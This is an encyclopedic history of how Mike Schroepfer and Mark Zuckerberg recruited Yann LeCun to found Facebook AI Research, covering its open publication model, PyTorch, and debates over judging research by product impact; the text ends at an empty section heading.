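# How Mike Schroepfer and Mark Zuckerberg recruited Yann LeCun and founded Facebook AI Research

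## How Facebook recruited Yann LeCun in 2013

Facebook AI Research (FAIR) is a laboratory that Facebook founded in December 2013 for long-term research on artificial intelligence. Facebook's parent company took the name Meta in 2021, and the F in FAIR now stands for "Fundamental". Facebook had never had a research lab, so Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, and Mike Schroepfer, its chief technology officer, needed someone who could build one as well as run it. They recruited Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University (NYU), who turned the company down twice before he agreed.

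Schroepfer studied computer science at Stanford and ran engineering at Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, before joining Facebook as head of engineering in 2008. His main task was to keep the site running as its users multiplied. Cade Metz and Mike Isaac (2019), in a New York Times profile reprinted by the NZ Herald, write that when he was promoted to chief technology officer in 2013, he was asked to find new areas of technology for the company to explore. His experience was in infrastructure and managing engineers, not AI. Zuckerberg told them that Schroepfer's "superpower" was his ability to "coach and build teams across very diverse problem areas", which is close to what a new lab would need.

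LeCun, born near Paris in 1960, joined AT&T's Bell Labs in 1988. There he developed the convolutional network, a program that looks for the same small patterns at every position in an image, so it can recognize a digit wherever it sits on the page. AT&T sold check-reading machines that used this work. By the late 1990s, these machines read about 20 percent of checks written in the United States, according to NYU figures that AFP (2013) cited in *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab*. LeCun moved to NYU in 2003 and later became the founding director of its Center for Data Science.

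### The competition for deep-learning researchers

Convolutional networks are a type of neural network. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. In training, the program receives an example with the right answer and adjusts its weights slightly toward values that would have produced that answer. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers. Older methods relied on experts to specify which image features mattered, but a deep network learns the features itself, starting with edges and corners in the first layers, then simple shapes, and eventually dogs or people.

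Most computer scientists had lost interest in neural networks by the late 1990s, but LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal kept working on them. In 2012 Hinton and two graduate students entered a deep network in the ImageNet contest, where software has to identify 1,000 types of object in photographs. MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* (2015) reports that their program found the right answer within five guesses about 85 percent of the time, more than ten percentage points better than the runner-up. Google bought the company that Hinton and the students had founded. Microsoft was already using deep learning to translate speech, and the Chinese search company Baidu opened a lab in Silicon Valley.

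These companies were all trying to hire from a very small group of people. In a 2026 interview on Tom Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning*, LeCun recalled that when Hinton's student presented the winning network to a packed room, only a handful of people there knew what a convolutional network was. Many of those who did had studied or worked with LeCun. Metz and Isaac report that the field's stars were earning millions or tens of millions of dollars over four or five years.

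### Facebook's starting point

Facebook was late to adopt neural networks. In 2013, Zuckerberg, Schroepfer and other Facebook leaders were reviewing the company's first decade and asking what would sustain it through the next one or two, according to Popular Science's *Inside Facebook's artificial intelligence lab*. The company already used machine learning to choose what people saw in their news feeds, but its methods were much simpler than the neural networks of the day. Some of its engineers had begun to experiment with convolutional networks.

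By September 2013, Facebook had a group of eight people known internally as the AI team. MIT Technology Review described it in an article that Salon reprinted as *Facebook launches advanced AI effort to find meaning in your posts* (2013). Srinivas Narayanan, an engineering manager helping to assemble the group, said it would work on Facebook's products and on general research that the company would make public. Schroepfer also spoke for the effort, mostly about the news feed, so he was publicly associated with deep learning at Facebook about three months before the company announced LeCun's appointment.

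Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, a former student of LeCun's, left Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, for Facebook around the end of summer 2013. LeCun told The Daily Beast that December that Ranzato had very quickly gotten good results on problems Facebook cared about, and that these results impressed Zuckerberg enough that he thought it was time for a research lab. On an earnings call in October, Zuckerberg said the company had formed a group in September to do "world-class artificial intelligence research".

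LeCun told Mitchell that Facebook considered buying a startup or hiring a number of junior people, then decided to first hire someone senior who would attract the junior ones. That seems a sound judgment, since the field was small and so many of the candidates had studied under its senior researchers. It also meant that Facebook had very few people to choose from for the first hire.

### The talks with LeCun

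LeCun gave the fullest early account in an interview with the reporter ML Ball for NYU's Center for Data Science, soon after his appointment. Facebook first called both LeCun and Bengio for advice on how to get into deep learning. That call put LeCun in touch with Schroepfer, and the company asked LeCun whether he would be interested in joining.

LeCun said no. He was happy at NYU and saw himself as an academic in the long term. He felt he could not do some of his work, such as computational neuroscience and robotics, in industry. He also did not want to leave New York. Facebook then asked him who else was good, and he gave them names.

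LeCun then spoke with Zuckerberg by telephone about the lab Zuckerberg wanted to create, and repeated that he would not leave NYU or New York. Later, on a trip to California, he visited Facebook and talked with Zuckerberg in person. By then he could see that Zuckerberg wanted an advanced lab with very ambitious goals, and Facebook now agreed that he could remain a professor part-time and stay in New York.

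When LeCun told the story again to Mitchell, he said that Facebook first approached him around the summer of 2013 and that Zuckerberg tried again at the end of November. Facebook announced the appointment on December 9, so the two sides took at most two weeks to reach a deal once the company was willing to accept his terms.

LeCun's 2026 account differs from his earlier NYU interview in a few ways. In 2026 he said the face-to-face talk took place at Zuckerberg's house, while in the NYU interview he had spoken of visiting Facebook. He left out the request for advice and the first contact with Schroepfer, and said he made his refusal to Zuckerberg. He also listed three conditions instead of two, adding that the lab would publish its research. These differences aren't serious contradictions, since a visit to the company could have included a visit to the house, and an interviewer from NYU would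 naturally have asked most about NYU. But for the order of events and who spoke to LeCun first, the NYU interview deserves more trust because it dates from the time, twelve years before the later account.

In 2026, LeCun recalled that Zuckerberg had read his papers and wanted software that could interpret content, and that he had no interest in using the lab to rank advertisements, which he called boring. Yet in December 2013 LeCun told The Daily Beast that the lab's short-term goals included ad placement, followed by analyzing images, video and audio in the medium term and, later, understanding users better. Zuckerberg may well have said what LeCun remembers, but Facebook had not ruled out using the lab for advertising when it opened.

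### What each side conceded

Facebook gave up having a full-time director at its headquarters in Menlo Park, California, but its New York office at 770 Broadway was just up the street from LeCun's office at NYU. LeCun told Ball that New York had many people in machine learning and data science, some with experience of industrial research, and that plenty of Europeans would move to New York but not to California. He had every reason to present the arrangement to his own university as good for everybody, but MIT Technology Review did find in 2015 that almost half of his researchers worked in the New York office.

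To join Facebook, LeCun mostly had to give up time at NYU. He stepped down as director of the Center for Data Science, which he had only recently got going, and by 2015 he was at NYU one day a week. He kept his students and postdocs, continued teaching, and expected to shift his university lab from applications toward principles. Facebook also agreed to a research partnership with NYU. He could then do academic-style work at NYU and lead projects at Facebook that were better suited to a company.

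LeCun has also said that Zuckerberg offered him a free hand. Speaking to Popular Science in 2015, he paraphrased the offer as "you pretty much have carte blanche" and said he was expected to build the best AI research lab in the world. In TNW's *How Facebook's Yann LeCun is charting a path to human-level artificial intelligence* (2020), he more cautiously described having "somewhat of a carte blanche" over how he organized the lab. In January 2026 he told the Financial Times that Facebook had been a "tabula rasa with a carte blanche" and that money was clearly not going to be a problem, as Frank Landymore reported for Futurism. These accounts are consistent over ten years, but they all come from LeCun and describe how he understood the offer.

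The chance to start a lab from nothing seems to have attracted LeCun as much as the freedom did. He had been a department head at AT&T's research labs and knew how to manage industrial research, but he had never had such a chance. Google already had a research organization, and he told Mitchell that he did not like the way it worked.

### The announcement and the hiring drive at Lake Tahoe

Facebook timed the news for the week of NIPS, the yearly machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, which NIPS (2013) held from December 5 to 10 in two casino hotels at Lake Tahoe. On Monday, December 9, LeCun wrote on his Facebook page that the company had created a lab with the "ambitious, long-term goal of bringing about major advances in Artificial Intelligence". Drobnis (2013), in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence*, reproduced the post, including its last line: "And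 we are hiring!" Schroepfer made the company's statement to the press, praising LeCun's "groundbreaking research in deep learning and computer vision". LeCun would start in January, with teams in Menlo Park, New York and London. (Facebook had planned to put its first European lab in London. After studying where the talent was, it chose Paris instead, where it would face less competition.)

Some researchers had already heard. Zuckerberg had held a small reception for leading figures in the field the night before, and he spent the rest of his visit recruiting, according to an article in The Conversation. Metz and Isaac describe his attempt to recruit Clément Farabet, an NYU researcher who regarded LeCun as a mentor. Farabet came to the penthouse suite at Harrah's on the Sunday of the conference. Zuckerberg paced in his socks for half an hour and told him that AI was "the next big thing", while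 Schroepfer sat on the couch and occasionally spoke up to reinforce a point. Farabet later said that Zuckerberg knew the name of every researcher in the field and "basically wanted to hire everybody".

Farabet, a member of LeCun's circle, did not take the job, even though LeCun was on board and Zuckerberg made the pitch in person. He had other prospects, and went on to create an AI startup, which Twitter later bought.

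Zuckerberg also answered questions for half an hour at a workshop on deep learning. Alex Rubinsteyn and a co-author complained in *NIPS and the Zuckerberg Visit* (2013) about guards at the door, rumors of secret acquisitions and a speaker who had not earned his place through research. Conference organizers replied in the comments that they had not invited him, that they had learned of his visit only a day or two before the conference, and that the session had directly affected two of the 35 workshops. Max Welling, one of the two conference chairs, was excited by the visit but worried about work that outsiders could not reproduce. He cited Zuckerberg's announcement that Facebook had built the best face-recognition system yet in just under three months. Ranzato had been at the company for about that long, so the announcement fits LeCun's story of fast early results, although Welling did not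 say who built the system.

### Who deserves the credit

People who were not part of the talks have often credited Zuckerberg alone with recruiting LeCun. The article in The Conversation presented the lab as Zuckerberg's response to Google's purchase of Hinton's company. Popular Science mentioned Schroepfer in the stock-taking of 2013 but said Zuckerberg hired Ranzato and then pursued LeCun. In a post for the lab's tenth anniversary, Meta (2023) described Zuckerberg's trip to the conference and his partnership with LeCun but left out Schroepfer. Its author had joined the company only six years earlier. Schroepfer was at Lake Tahoe too, so the post is at least incomplete.

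LeCun usually names both Zuckerberg and Schroepfer when he describes how Facebook recruited him, although he told The Daily Beast that the decision to start a lab was Zuckerberg's. In the NYU interview, he mentions Schroepfer by name before anyone else at Facebook. In 2015 he said that he "started talking with Schroepfer and Mark", and in 2026 he credited the two of them with the long-term vision that won him over. Engadget's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist is leaving the company after 12 years* quotes a post in which he thanked four executives, including Zuckerberg and Schroepfer, but he was thanking them for supporting FAIR over those years, not for founding it.

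The strongest claim for Schroepfer's role comes from a Fortune article, *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems?* (Kahn, 2020). Kahn writes that Schroepfer "pushed for FAIR's creation" at a company that had been reluctant to do research without a product attached. This is probably Schroepfer's own version, since the sentence reports what he told Kahn. It is plausible and does not conflict with LeCun's account, because a chief technology officer can argue for a lab that only the chief executive can approve. But nobody else has described Schroepfer making the case. In *A Note From Mark Zuckerberg* (Zuckerberg, 2021), the message to staff about Schroepfer's departure as chief technology officer, Zuckerberg thanked him for helping to develop "new technologies like AI and VR" but did not mention FAIR, though this was an obvious occasion to do so.

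There is better evidence about hiring after LeCun joined. Metz and Isaac write that Schroepfer brought in dozens of leading researchers from places such as Google, NYU and the University of Montreal. As director, LeCun must share the credit for that. He told MIT Technology Review that he had hired everyone he could who was working on language.

Schroepfer was an early sponsor of the lab, LeCun's first named contact at the company, and later one of its main recruiters. Conversations with Zuckerberg changed LeCun's mind, and Zuckerberg agreed to his terms. So far, the only evidence that the idea of a lab started with Schroepfer is his own account.

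## The open, academic-style research model

LeCun told Popular Science in 2015 that to attract good researchers, a lab must set ambitious long-term goals, give people some freedom in their work, and be very open about its research. FAIR's rules followed from this. Researchers chose their own problems, published nearly everything, released much of their code, and could also hold a university post.

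### How the rules worked

In 2018 Facebook wrote that FAIR's researchers had "the freedom to control their own agenda". Former staff describe similar freedom. In *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*, Goldman (2025) quotes one who left in 2021 as saying that you could "pitch a project to your manager and just do it", whether in robotics, computer vision or speech recognition. William Falcon, who did some of his doctoral research at FAIR in 2019, told Goldman that working there was like being a professor with far more computing power and a lot of money.

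Researchers could also spend years on a problem. According to Facebook's post for the lab's fifth anniversary, FAIR spent three years looking for a better method of machine translation before it published one in 2017. Facebook badly needed better translation, so research that FAIR's scientists chose freely could still serve the company's interests.

LeCun said in 2015 that "pretty much everything we do is published", and in 2020 TNW reported that the lab still published almost all of its work. Researchers posted papers online without waiting for a journal. In 2014 they described memory networks, which store facts from a text and use them to answer questions about it. Given a short summary of *The Lord of the Rings*, the program could answer a question about where the ring ended up. LeCun told TNW that DeepMind, Google's London lab, was working on a very similar idea and released its own paper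 three days later to avoid being completely scooped. FAIR got the credit by publishing early, as a university group would.

The lab released code on the same principle, though only "where possible", according to Facebook's anniversary post. One example is fastText, a 2016 program that sorts text into categories and can process words that weren't in its training data by using fragments of three or four letters. By 2018 it was available in 157 languages, and Facebook was using it to classify text in 19.

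LeCun's part-time post at NYU became a model for others. Rob Fergus, who led FAIR's work on vision, also split his time with NYU. By 2018 Joelle Pineau had the same arrangement with McGill University in Montreal, Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra with Georgia Tech, and others with the University of Montreal, University College London and Tel Aviv University. They kept teaching and supervising students. Facebook compared them to professors of medicine or law who also practice.

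The universities still lost much of these people's time. Facebook said in 2018 that, in return, it was giving millions of dollars to the schools it had hired from, so that professors could spend less time raising money. It also supported doctoral students, who worked either with FAIR researchers or under their own professors on topics that interested FAIR.

When Facebook announced the lab's Paris office in June 2015, it already had an agreement with INRIA, the French national institute for computer science, that opened joint work to doctoral students, postdocs and established researchers. The office started with about five people. By 2018 it had increased its doctoral places from 15 to 40 under CIFRE, a French scheme that supports companies in employing PhD students, and Facebook had paid for ten servers for French public institutions.

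FAIR had about 30 research scientists and 15 engineers in 2015, with around 20 people in New York and a similar number in Menlo Park. By the end of 2018 it also had labs in Paris, Montreal, Tel Aviv, Seattle, Pittsburgh and London. In 2025 Goldman, citing the Financial Times, reported around 1,000 employees. Maginative's *Joelle Pineau, Head of Meta's AI Research, Announces Departure* gives 1,000 researchers in ten locations, but "employees" is probably the safer word, since FAIR had engineers from the start. Either way, the lab grew more than twentyfold in ten years.

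### The reasons for openness

LeCun's first reason was recruitment. He told TNW that a scientist's standing depends on intellectual impact, and that the best scientists will not join a company that forbids them to talk about their work. Pineau, who by then led FAIR, said in a 2024 MIT Sloan Management Review interview, *Building Connections Through Open Research*, that openness helped the lab keep people as well as hire them. This is the easiest of the reasons to believe, because most of the people Facebook wanted were academics, and it could offer them a freedom to discuss their work that more secretive companies could not.

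Openness was not enough to keep researchers, though. FAIR published the first version of Llama, its freely available language model, in February 2023, and more than half of the paper's 14 authors had left within six months. Two of the departing researchers founded the French company Mistral AI. Goldman, citing The Information, attributes many of these departures to an internal fight over computing resources. Any competitor can also use a well-known paper to identify researchers to hire, a drawback that LeCun and Pineau did not mention.

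Another reason is that outside scrutiny improves the work. Pineau said that researchers set themselves a higher standard when they know the world will examine their data, tests and results. She also said that after Meta released its models, people at universities and startups found flaws in them, contributed new data for testing them, and worked out ways to make them safer and to train them faster.

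Pineau said, however, that Meta often released its research models but not necessarily the ones running in its products, because releasing those would expose the products to attack. Outside researchers therefore could not examine the systems the public used in the same way as the released models.

User data limited openness in a similar way. In 2015, FAIR's Embed the World project was turning posts, comments, photos and videos into lists of numbers so that similar items got similar numbers. It could also represent a person by their past likes and interests. Other scientists could study the method, but to repeat the work they would have needed users' private posts, which Facebook could hardly share. Max Welling had worried about this when Zuckerberg came to NIPS in 2013. Even Llama, which Meta calls open source, does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, partly because Meta has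 not disclosed the training data, according to heise online's *FAIR*.

LeCun's broadest argument was that nobody could solve AI alone. He told Popular Science that the Hollywood story of an isolated man in Alaska who builds an intelligent machine was "completely impossible", and that even a big company could not do it by itself. In 2020 he told TNW that Facebook was never more than a few months ahead of Google in any one technology, so it had little to gain from secrecy. He said its real problem was that the science for many of the things it wanted to build did not exist yet, and that if other people advanced that science, Facebook could use the results too.

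Competitors could use Facebook's results too, but LeCun argued that a technology's value depends on a company's ability to put it into its services. In 2015, Facebook could put a working idea in front of 1.5 billion people within a month. A competitor with the same code did not have those users. Pineau agreed that the power of Meta's products came from the people using them, not from a "secret sauce".

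This argument is strong for a social network that uses AI to translate posts or sort photos, but much weaker when the AI model is itself the product. A company that sells a chatbot can use a published method to compete directly with the company that published it. Meta entered that market after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so it had more to lose from openness than Facebook did when LeCun set the rules.

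Some people think companies should not run labs like FAIR. Erik Meijer, a researcher and engineer whose team Meta laid off in 2022, told Goldman that companies wanting fundamental research should give universities money without conditions, and that their own labs should work closely with product teams. His objection is reasonable, but funding universities would not have replaced everything FAIR did. As Pineau pointed out, training a large language model takes thousands of expensive processors and a strong engineering team to keep them running, and universities find it hard to provide either.

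### PyTorch

PyTorch, a library of ready-made code for building and training neural networks, is the best example of what Facebook gained by giving work away. It grew out of Torch, an older library that LeCun had helped to develop. FAIR improved Torch with researchers at Twitter and DeepMind, and released its own additions in 2015. Torch's users wrote their programs in Lua, a language few other scientists used.

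Soumith Chintala, one of PyTorch's creators, has described how the project began. In early 2016 a student named Adam Paszke wrote to him looking for an internship. FAIR's Torch team then had about three people, according to Chintala (2023). He asked Paszke to build the next version of Torch with a modern design, and Sam Gross, who was between projects, joined full-time. They kept Torch's fast low-level code and built a new library on top of it for Python, which most machine-learning researchers already knew. They also made sure people could carry over models saved in Torch.

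Facebook announced PyTorch at the beginning of 2017, and outsiders soon added to it. PyTorch's website credits a group at Berkeley with popular programs that turn one kind of image into another, such as CycleGAN. Researchers at Harvard and the translation company Systran used PyTorch to develop translation software. Salesforce contributed a type of network for processing sequences, which ran two to 17 times faster than a standard one. Facebook could use all of this work without paying for it.

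In *Facebook AI's friendly battle of researchers versus devs finds PyTorch triumphant*, Schroepfer recalled a "knock-out, drag-out debate" with LeCun over whether a tool for researchers should also run Facebook's products. Schroepfer thought AI might be like making a prototype on a 3-D printer and then casting the final version in concrete. Engineers would use a completely separate set of tools for production, where speed matters most. LeCun insisted that one tool could do both jobs.

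Facebook eventually settled on LeCun's answer. In 2018 it combined PyTorch with Caffe2, its existing production software, which was then running neural networks on more than a billion phones. Facebook's *PyTorch adds new dev tools* (2019) reports that the company was using the combined version for its translation services by the following year. Facebook (2021) announced in June that it was moving all its AI systems to PyTorch. Schroepfer's concern about performance was still fair, since PyTorch had to absorb much of Caffe2 before replacing it.

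Microsoft planned to offer PyTorch 1.0 on its cloud service, and Amazon already supported an earlier version, according to Facebook's *Announcing PyTorch 1.0 for both research and production*. Stanford, Berkeley and Caltech taught courses with PyTorch, so many graduates the company might want to hire would already know Facebook's main tool. In 2022 Meta transferred control of the project to a foundation under the Linux Foundation but remained its largest contributor, according to an online profile titled *Meta AI*. By the company's own figures in Meta (2025), 63 percent of training models and 70 percent of AI research implementations use PyTorch.

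But PyTorch was easy to give away. Facebook did not sell programming tools, so it lost no revenue when Google or Microsoft used PyTorch. PyTorch's success is therefore weak evidence about whether a company should also publish the models it competes with.

### Later changes to the publication rules

Meta continued to promise openness as it reorganized its AI groups. When it moved FAIR into its virtual-reality division in June 2022, it said the lab's charter, including "open science", would not change (Meta, 2022). In a 2023 post marking FAIR's tenth anniversary, Meta called the freedom to do exploratory research the most important thing FAIR had. Pineau said in 2024 that Zuckerberg strongly supported releasing models and that she did not expect this to stop very soon.

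By April 2025, Goldman had spoken to seven former employees, many of whom said that open-ended research had been withering and that FAIR got less computing power than the teams working on generative AI. One said the lab had peaked around 2019. Former employees are not the most neutral sources, but Meta would neither confirm nor deny the claim about computing power. It told her that it remained strongly committed to FAIR. LeCun called the moment "a new beginning", in which a separate product group would leave FAIR free for long-term work.

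The rule on publishing changed a few months later. Around the start of October 2025, The Information reported that FAIR's research now had to pass an additional review before publication. Some members saw this as a new restriction on their freedom. According to the report, Meta had been pushing the lab to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research, which can help competitors. LeCun was so bothered that he mused to colleagues in September about quitting as FAIR's chief scientist.

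Meta disputed the impression this gave. Its spokesperson told The Information that research was one of the main pillars of its AI organization and that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing", as heise online also reported. Both accounts could be true, since an extra review can delay a paper or discourage its authors without forbidding publication. Such a review would still be a real change for a lab that had routinely published almost everything.

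LeCun's view had not softened by late 2025, when he said that unpublished work is not really research. This claim goes further than his argument about recruitment because it makes publication part of the scientific work, not just a benefit for researchers.

According to a 2026 profile by AI Engineer, FAIR still shares papers, code, models and demos. Rob Fergus now leads the lab, as LeCun has left to found a company. Its recent work includes V-JEPA 2, a model that learns from video to predict what will happen and can help a robot arm pick up and place objects. PulseAugur's *Meta FAIR* lists NeuralSet, a 2026 release that connects neuroscience data with AI models. Older releases also remain in use. In July, Meta's *Reimagining Independence* described how the University of Pittsburgh was using two families of the company's vision models, SAM and DINO, in assistive robotics.

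Meta has also continued to work with universities, though not all of that work comes from FAIR. In March 2026, Meta published with researchers from NYU, Duke and Princeton, according to There's An AI For That, a site that lists new papers. In October, Meta's *Solving Open Research Problems Together* (2026) presented six mathematics papers that outside mathematicians produced with help from Muse Spark, the company's language model. We can't tell from these examples how much the extra review has held back, since papers Meta never released would not appear on any list.

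The company as a whole has meanwhile turned back toward openness. In August 2026 it said it would focus on open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). It released one, Muse Glimmer, and promised the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Zuckerberg published an essay of more than 6,000 words to explain the policy and set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their models proprietary.

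## How Schroepfer explained and judged the lab in public

Facebook had long avoided research that wasn't tied to a product, so creating FAIR was "a big change for the company", as Schroepfer told Kahn in 2020. He spent years explaining it to reporters, developers and other researchers.

In September 2013, before LeCun had agreed to join, Schroepfer called the news feed Facebook's "killer app" and an obvious place to use deep learning. According to the article Salon reprinted, the average user could have seen about 1,500 updates, and Facebook's software cut these to the 30 to 60 it rated most important. People were now checking the feed on their phones while they waited for a friend or a coffee, so Facebook had only minutes to show them the right updates. Schroepfer also thought deep learning could organize people's photos or pick the best one to share.

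An ordinary engineering team could have done all of this, so it gave Facebook a good reason to adopt deep learning, but not yet a reason to let scientists choose their own problems.

### The Lord of the Rings demonstration

In March 2015 Schroepfer made a more ambitious case for the lab at F8, Facebook's yearly developer conference. He presented FAIR alongside other long-term investments, including virtual reality and aircraft that would bring internet access to remote places, according to Facebook's *F8 2015* (2015). He also showed software that could tell figure skating from roller skating in videos. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that such systems could understand "deep, minute differences".

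He also showed FAIR's memory network answering questions about *The Lord of the Rings*. An ordinary neural network has no good place to keep the facts of a story it has just read. *Memory Networks* (Weston, Chopra and Bordes, 2014) added a separate long-term memory that the network could write to and read from. To answer where the ring is, the network may need to combine a sentence about who took the ring with another about where he went.

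According to Business Insider, Schroepfer said the answers showed that the program understood how people, objects and time in the story were related. That was a generous description, because the program could connect a few statements from a short synopsis, which is much easier than following a novel. But the demonstration gave the public an idea of FAIR's goal, which was to build computers that could use context as well as recognize patterns.

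### The November 2015 results

Schroepfer made his most detailed case on November 3, 2015, in a post on Facebook's engineering blog. That day he also spoke about the company's ten-year vision at Web Summit, a technology conference in Dublin, according to Hot Press' *Facebook at Web Summit* (2015).

The post began with the news feed again. He wrote that the data Facebook had to consider when it put together a person's feed was growing by about 50 percent a year, while people's waking hours stayed the same. The best answer he could think of was software that could sort through it all. He told reporters at a briefing that Facebook needed systems that would "help us understand the world and help us filter it better" (Bailey, 2015, *Facebook wants to tap robot brains to do your bidding*).

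He then gave results in vision, language, prediction and planning, the abilities he thought a digital assistant would need. (Facebook was running a small test of one, called M.)

The vision result concerned segmentation, or working out which parts of a picture belong to which object. Schroepfer illustrated the problem with a photo of overlapping zebras, which are hard for a person to count, and a computer starts with only pixels. He wrote that FAIR's new system was 30 percent faster than most others and needed only a tenth of the training data. Needing less data may have mattered more than the speed, because people usually have to label training pictures by hand. But Schroepfer did not say which systems he was comparing it with or how accurate it was, either in this post or in the shorter company version he published as *New Milestones in Artificial Intelligence Research*, so it is hard to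 tell from the announcements alone how big an advance this was.

In language, FAIR had scaled its memory networks from tens of lines of text to data sets with more than 100,000 questions, and had combined them with image recognition. In a video, the resulting program answered spoken questions about a photo of a baby, including what the baby was doing and what kind of room he was in. Schroepfer said this could one day help the hundreds of millions of people with impaired vision take part when friends shared photos, though he called the work very early.

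For prediction, FAIR had built a program that looked at stacked blocks and judged whether they would fall. After a few months' work, it was right 90 percent of the time, better than most people. Schroepfer wanted to show that a machine could learn how the world works by observing it, much as people know without being taught that a pen will drop if they push it off a desk. He acknowledged that computers could not yet do this in general, and that FAIR's progress in vision and language still depended on supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers. The block program was a promising first step, but it answered only one yes-or-no question about one kind of scene.

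The example of planning was a program that played Go. The first two moves can be played in 400 ways in chess and in close to 130,000 ways in Go, and a program cannot search far ahead through that many possibilities. Strong human players often recognize good positions by eye, so FAIR combined search with a pattern-recognition system from its vision team. Schroepfer wrote that after a few months the program matched the other published AI systems and was as good as "a very strong human player". He added that the best humans still beat the best programs.

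Schroepfer's claim about Go was soon out of date. On January 27, 2016, DeepMind unveiled AlphaGo, which had already beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, writes that the match had taken place a few months earlier, so DeepMind was probably well ahead by the time Schroepfer published his post. He had compared FAIR's program only with published systems, and AlphaGo was still a secret. Two weeks before the unveiling, LeCun said that such a machine was unlikely to exist. AlphaGo went on to beat Lee Sedol, the best player of the previous decade. Like FAIR's program, it combined search with neural networks, so FAIR had chosen a sound method but was behind in using it.

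Schroepfer told reporters in November that some of this work might take years to reach Facebook's services. That was a fair warning, and it allowed more time for results than his promises about the news feed in 2013.

### From helping science to removing harmful posts

In January 2016 Schroepfer spoke at a symposium on the future of AI that LeCun and his NYU colleagues had organized. He said AI's power was that it could "solve problems that scale to the whole planet", according to The Register's *Eric Schmidt, for one, welcomes our new robot overlords* (2016). Afterward he wrote in a post about the event, reproduced in SiliconANGLE's *Facebook CTO in NYC shares his thoughts on the future* (2016), that Facebook had recognized from the start that the big problems in AI needed a separate group that worked in the open with other researchers. In 2015 FAIR published more than 40 papers and worked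 with over 20 researchers from outside institutions.

He now argued that the lab's work would benefit people far beyond Facebook. At the symposium he had learned that image recognition could spot melanoma nearly as well as the best dermatologists, find planets in data from the Kepler space telescope, and help more than two million cars brake automatically. He did not say that any of these uses relied on FAIR's research. His examples from Facebook were stronger evidence of what AI did for the company. Every day, AI translated billions of conversations and made tens of trillions of predictions for the news feed.

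Schroepfer was also open about how little the systems understood. He wrote that it was still trivial to stump the best of them with tasks a toddler could do. In a later talk, VentureBeat reports, he spent most of a minute asking the audience whether a pepperoni pizza was vegetarian. A program may recognize the pizza in a photo but fail to answer because it doesn't know that pepperoni is meat.

By 2019 Schroepfer was defending Facebook's AI under much greater pressure. In the New York Times interviews that the NZ Herald reprinted, he recalled the original plan to "build a new kind of research lab" that would help the company recognize faces, target ads, organize the feed, translate posts and run chatbots. He and his recruits now spent much of their time on finding and removing harmful content. In two of the interviews he first said AI could be the solution, but he conceded that the number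 of such posts was "never going to go to zero". This admission is more believable than his earlier optimism, because Facebook had arranged the interviews partly to show how well its AI was catching those posts.

### The product test

Schroepfer explained his standard for FAIR most clearly in the 2020 interview with Kahn. He judged the lab by its effect on Facebook's products, as he would a product team, but gave it more time. He thought FAIR had done well by this measure because it had delivered "a whole bunch of things that are in production", and he found its impact fairly easy to justify.

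Jerome Pesenti, who then ran both research and applied AI at Facebook, named four of them: PyTorch; automatic translation; a vision system that finds and classifies objects in images; and RoBERTa, a language program that helped detect hate speech and bullying. RoBERTa made automatic moderation possible even in languages such as Burmese, which have too little digital text to train a separate program.

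LeCun had a different aim. Kahn writes that he set up FAIR explicitly to create human-like intelligence. At a NIPS symposium in December 2015, LeCun declined to talk about human-level intelligence because "I don't know what that means really", according to HuffPost's *The AI Wars*. But in a 2026 talk on Dailymotion, he still said his current approach might lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", though not within a year.

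Pesenti rejected the usual name for this goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with the broad abilities of a person. "I don't believe in AGI," he told Kahn. He thought it was wrong to treat human intelligence as a single, general-purpose system, and he disliked the term's association with the Singularity, a hypothetical point when machines surpass people. He preferred goals such as software that could apply a skill from one task to another or learn from less data.

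Pesenti and LeCun disagreed less than this suggests. In Communications of the ACM's *Q&A*, LeCun listed reasoning and learning without labeled examples among his main interests, and the second is much the same as learning from less data. They could have agreed on which projects to fund while disagreeing about where those projects would lead. Schroepfer's standard was the one that could have changed which projects they chose, because a project might bring machines closer to human learning without ever improving a Facebook product.

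### Can product impact measure fundamental research?

LeCun told Communications of the ACM that he didn't think Facebook's leaders had expected quick results, but he said much of FAIR's work had had a "fairly continuous product impact". Where there was no obvious product, he said, the approach was "let us work on it for a few years first". If he was right, the steady successes gave slower projects more time, and the conflict between his goal and Schroepfer's test was mild in practice.

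Still, product impact depends on what a company happens to need. Schroepfer told Kahn that Facebook's troubles with harmful content had created "a much clearer path to impact for certain kinds of technologies". Language research became more valuable to Facebook after the 2016 election because the company was in trouble. Without that crisis, equally good research would have scored lower on product impact.

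LeCun's own main project is the opposite case, because it would have scored poorly all along on a test based on Meta's products, whether or not the science was good. In the 2026 talk he said he had spent about 15 years trying to make machines learn by predicting video, and had mostly failed for the first ten. His early programs tried to predict every pixel, which is impossible when many different things could happen next. The newer ones predict a simplified description of the scene and leave out unpredictable details. When this began to work, most of the uses were in industries that Meta had little interest in. Fortune (2025) reports that LeCun expects such systems to take perhaps a decade to mature.

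Yet LeCun said that both Schroepfer and Zuckerberg had supported the project, so Schroepfer evidently didn't apply his own test to all research. In a 2025 episode of the podcast The Full Ratchet, *The Former CTO of Meta on DeepSeek, Lessons from Zuckerberg*, he described research as expensive and very likely to fail. He said it needed a rich backer, such as a government, a university or a large company, with a portfolio of projects or the patience to wait.

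That is a better way to use the test. Over ten years and dozens of projects, a few large successes can pay for many failures, and a company can reasonably ask whether they have. Its executives can use the answer to judge whether the lab was worth the money, but they need other scientists to tell them whether the research was good.

Patience also depends on who is in charge. LeCun said that in 2025 Meta pushed FAIR toward short-term objectives, though its leaders were still willing to support his own project. In June 2026 Meta's new head of AI research, Dawn Song, described the next frontier as "economically valuable" AI agents (Hale, 2026, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*). That goal is closer to Schroepfer's test than to LeCun's original goal.

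### Schroepfer's account since 2022

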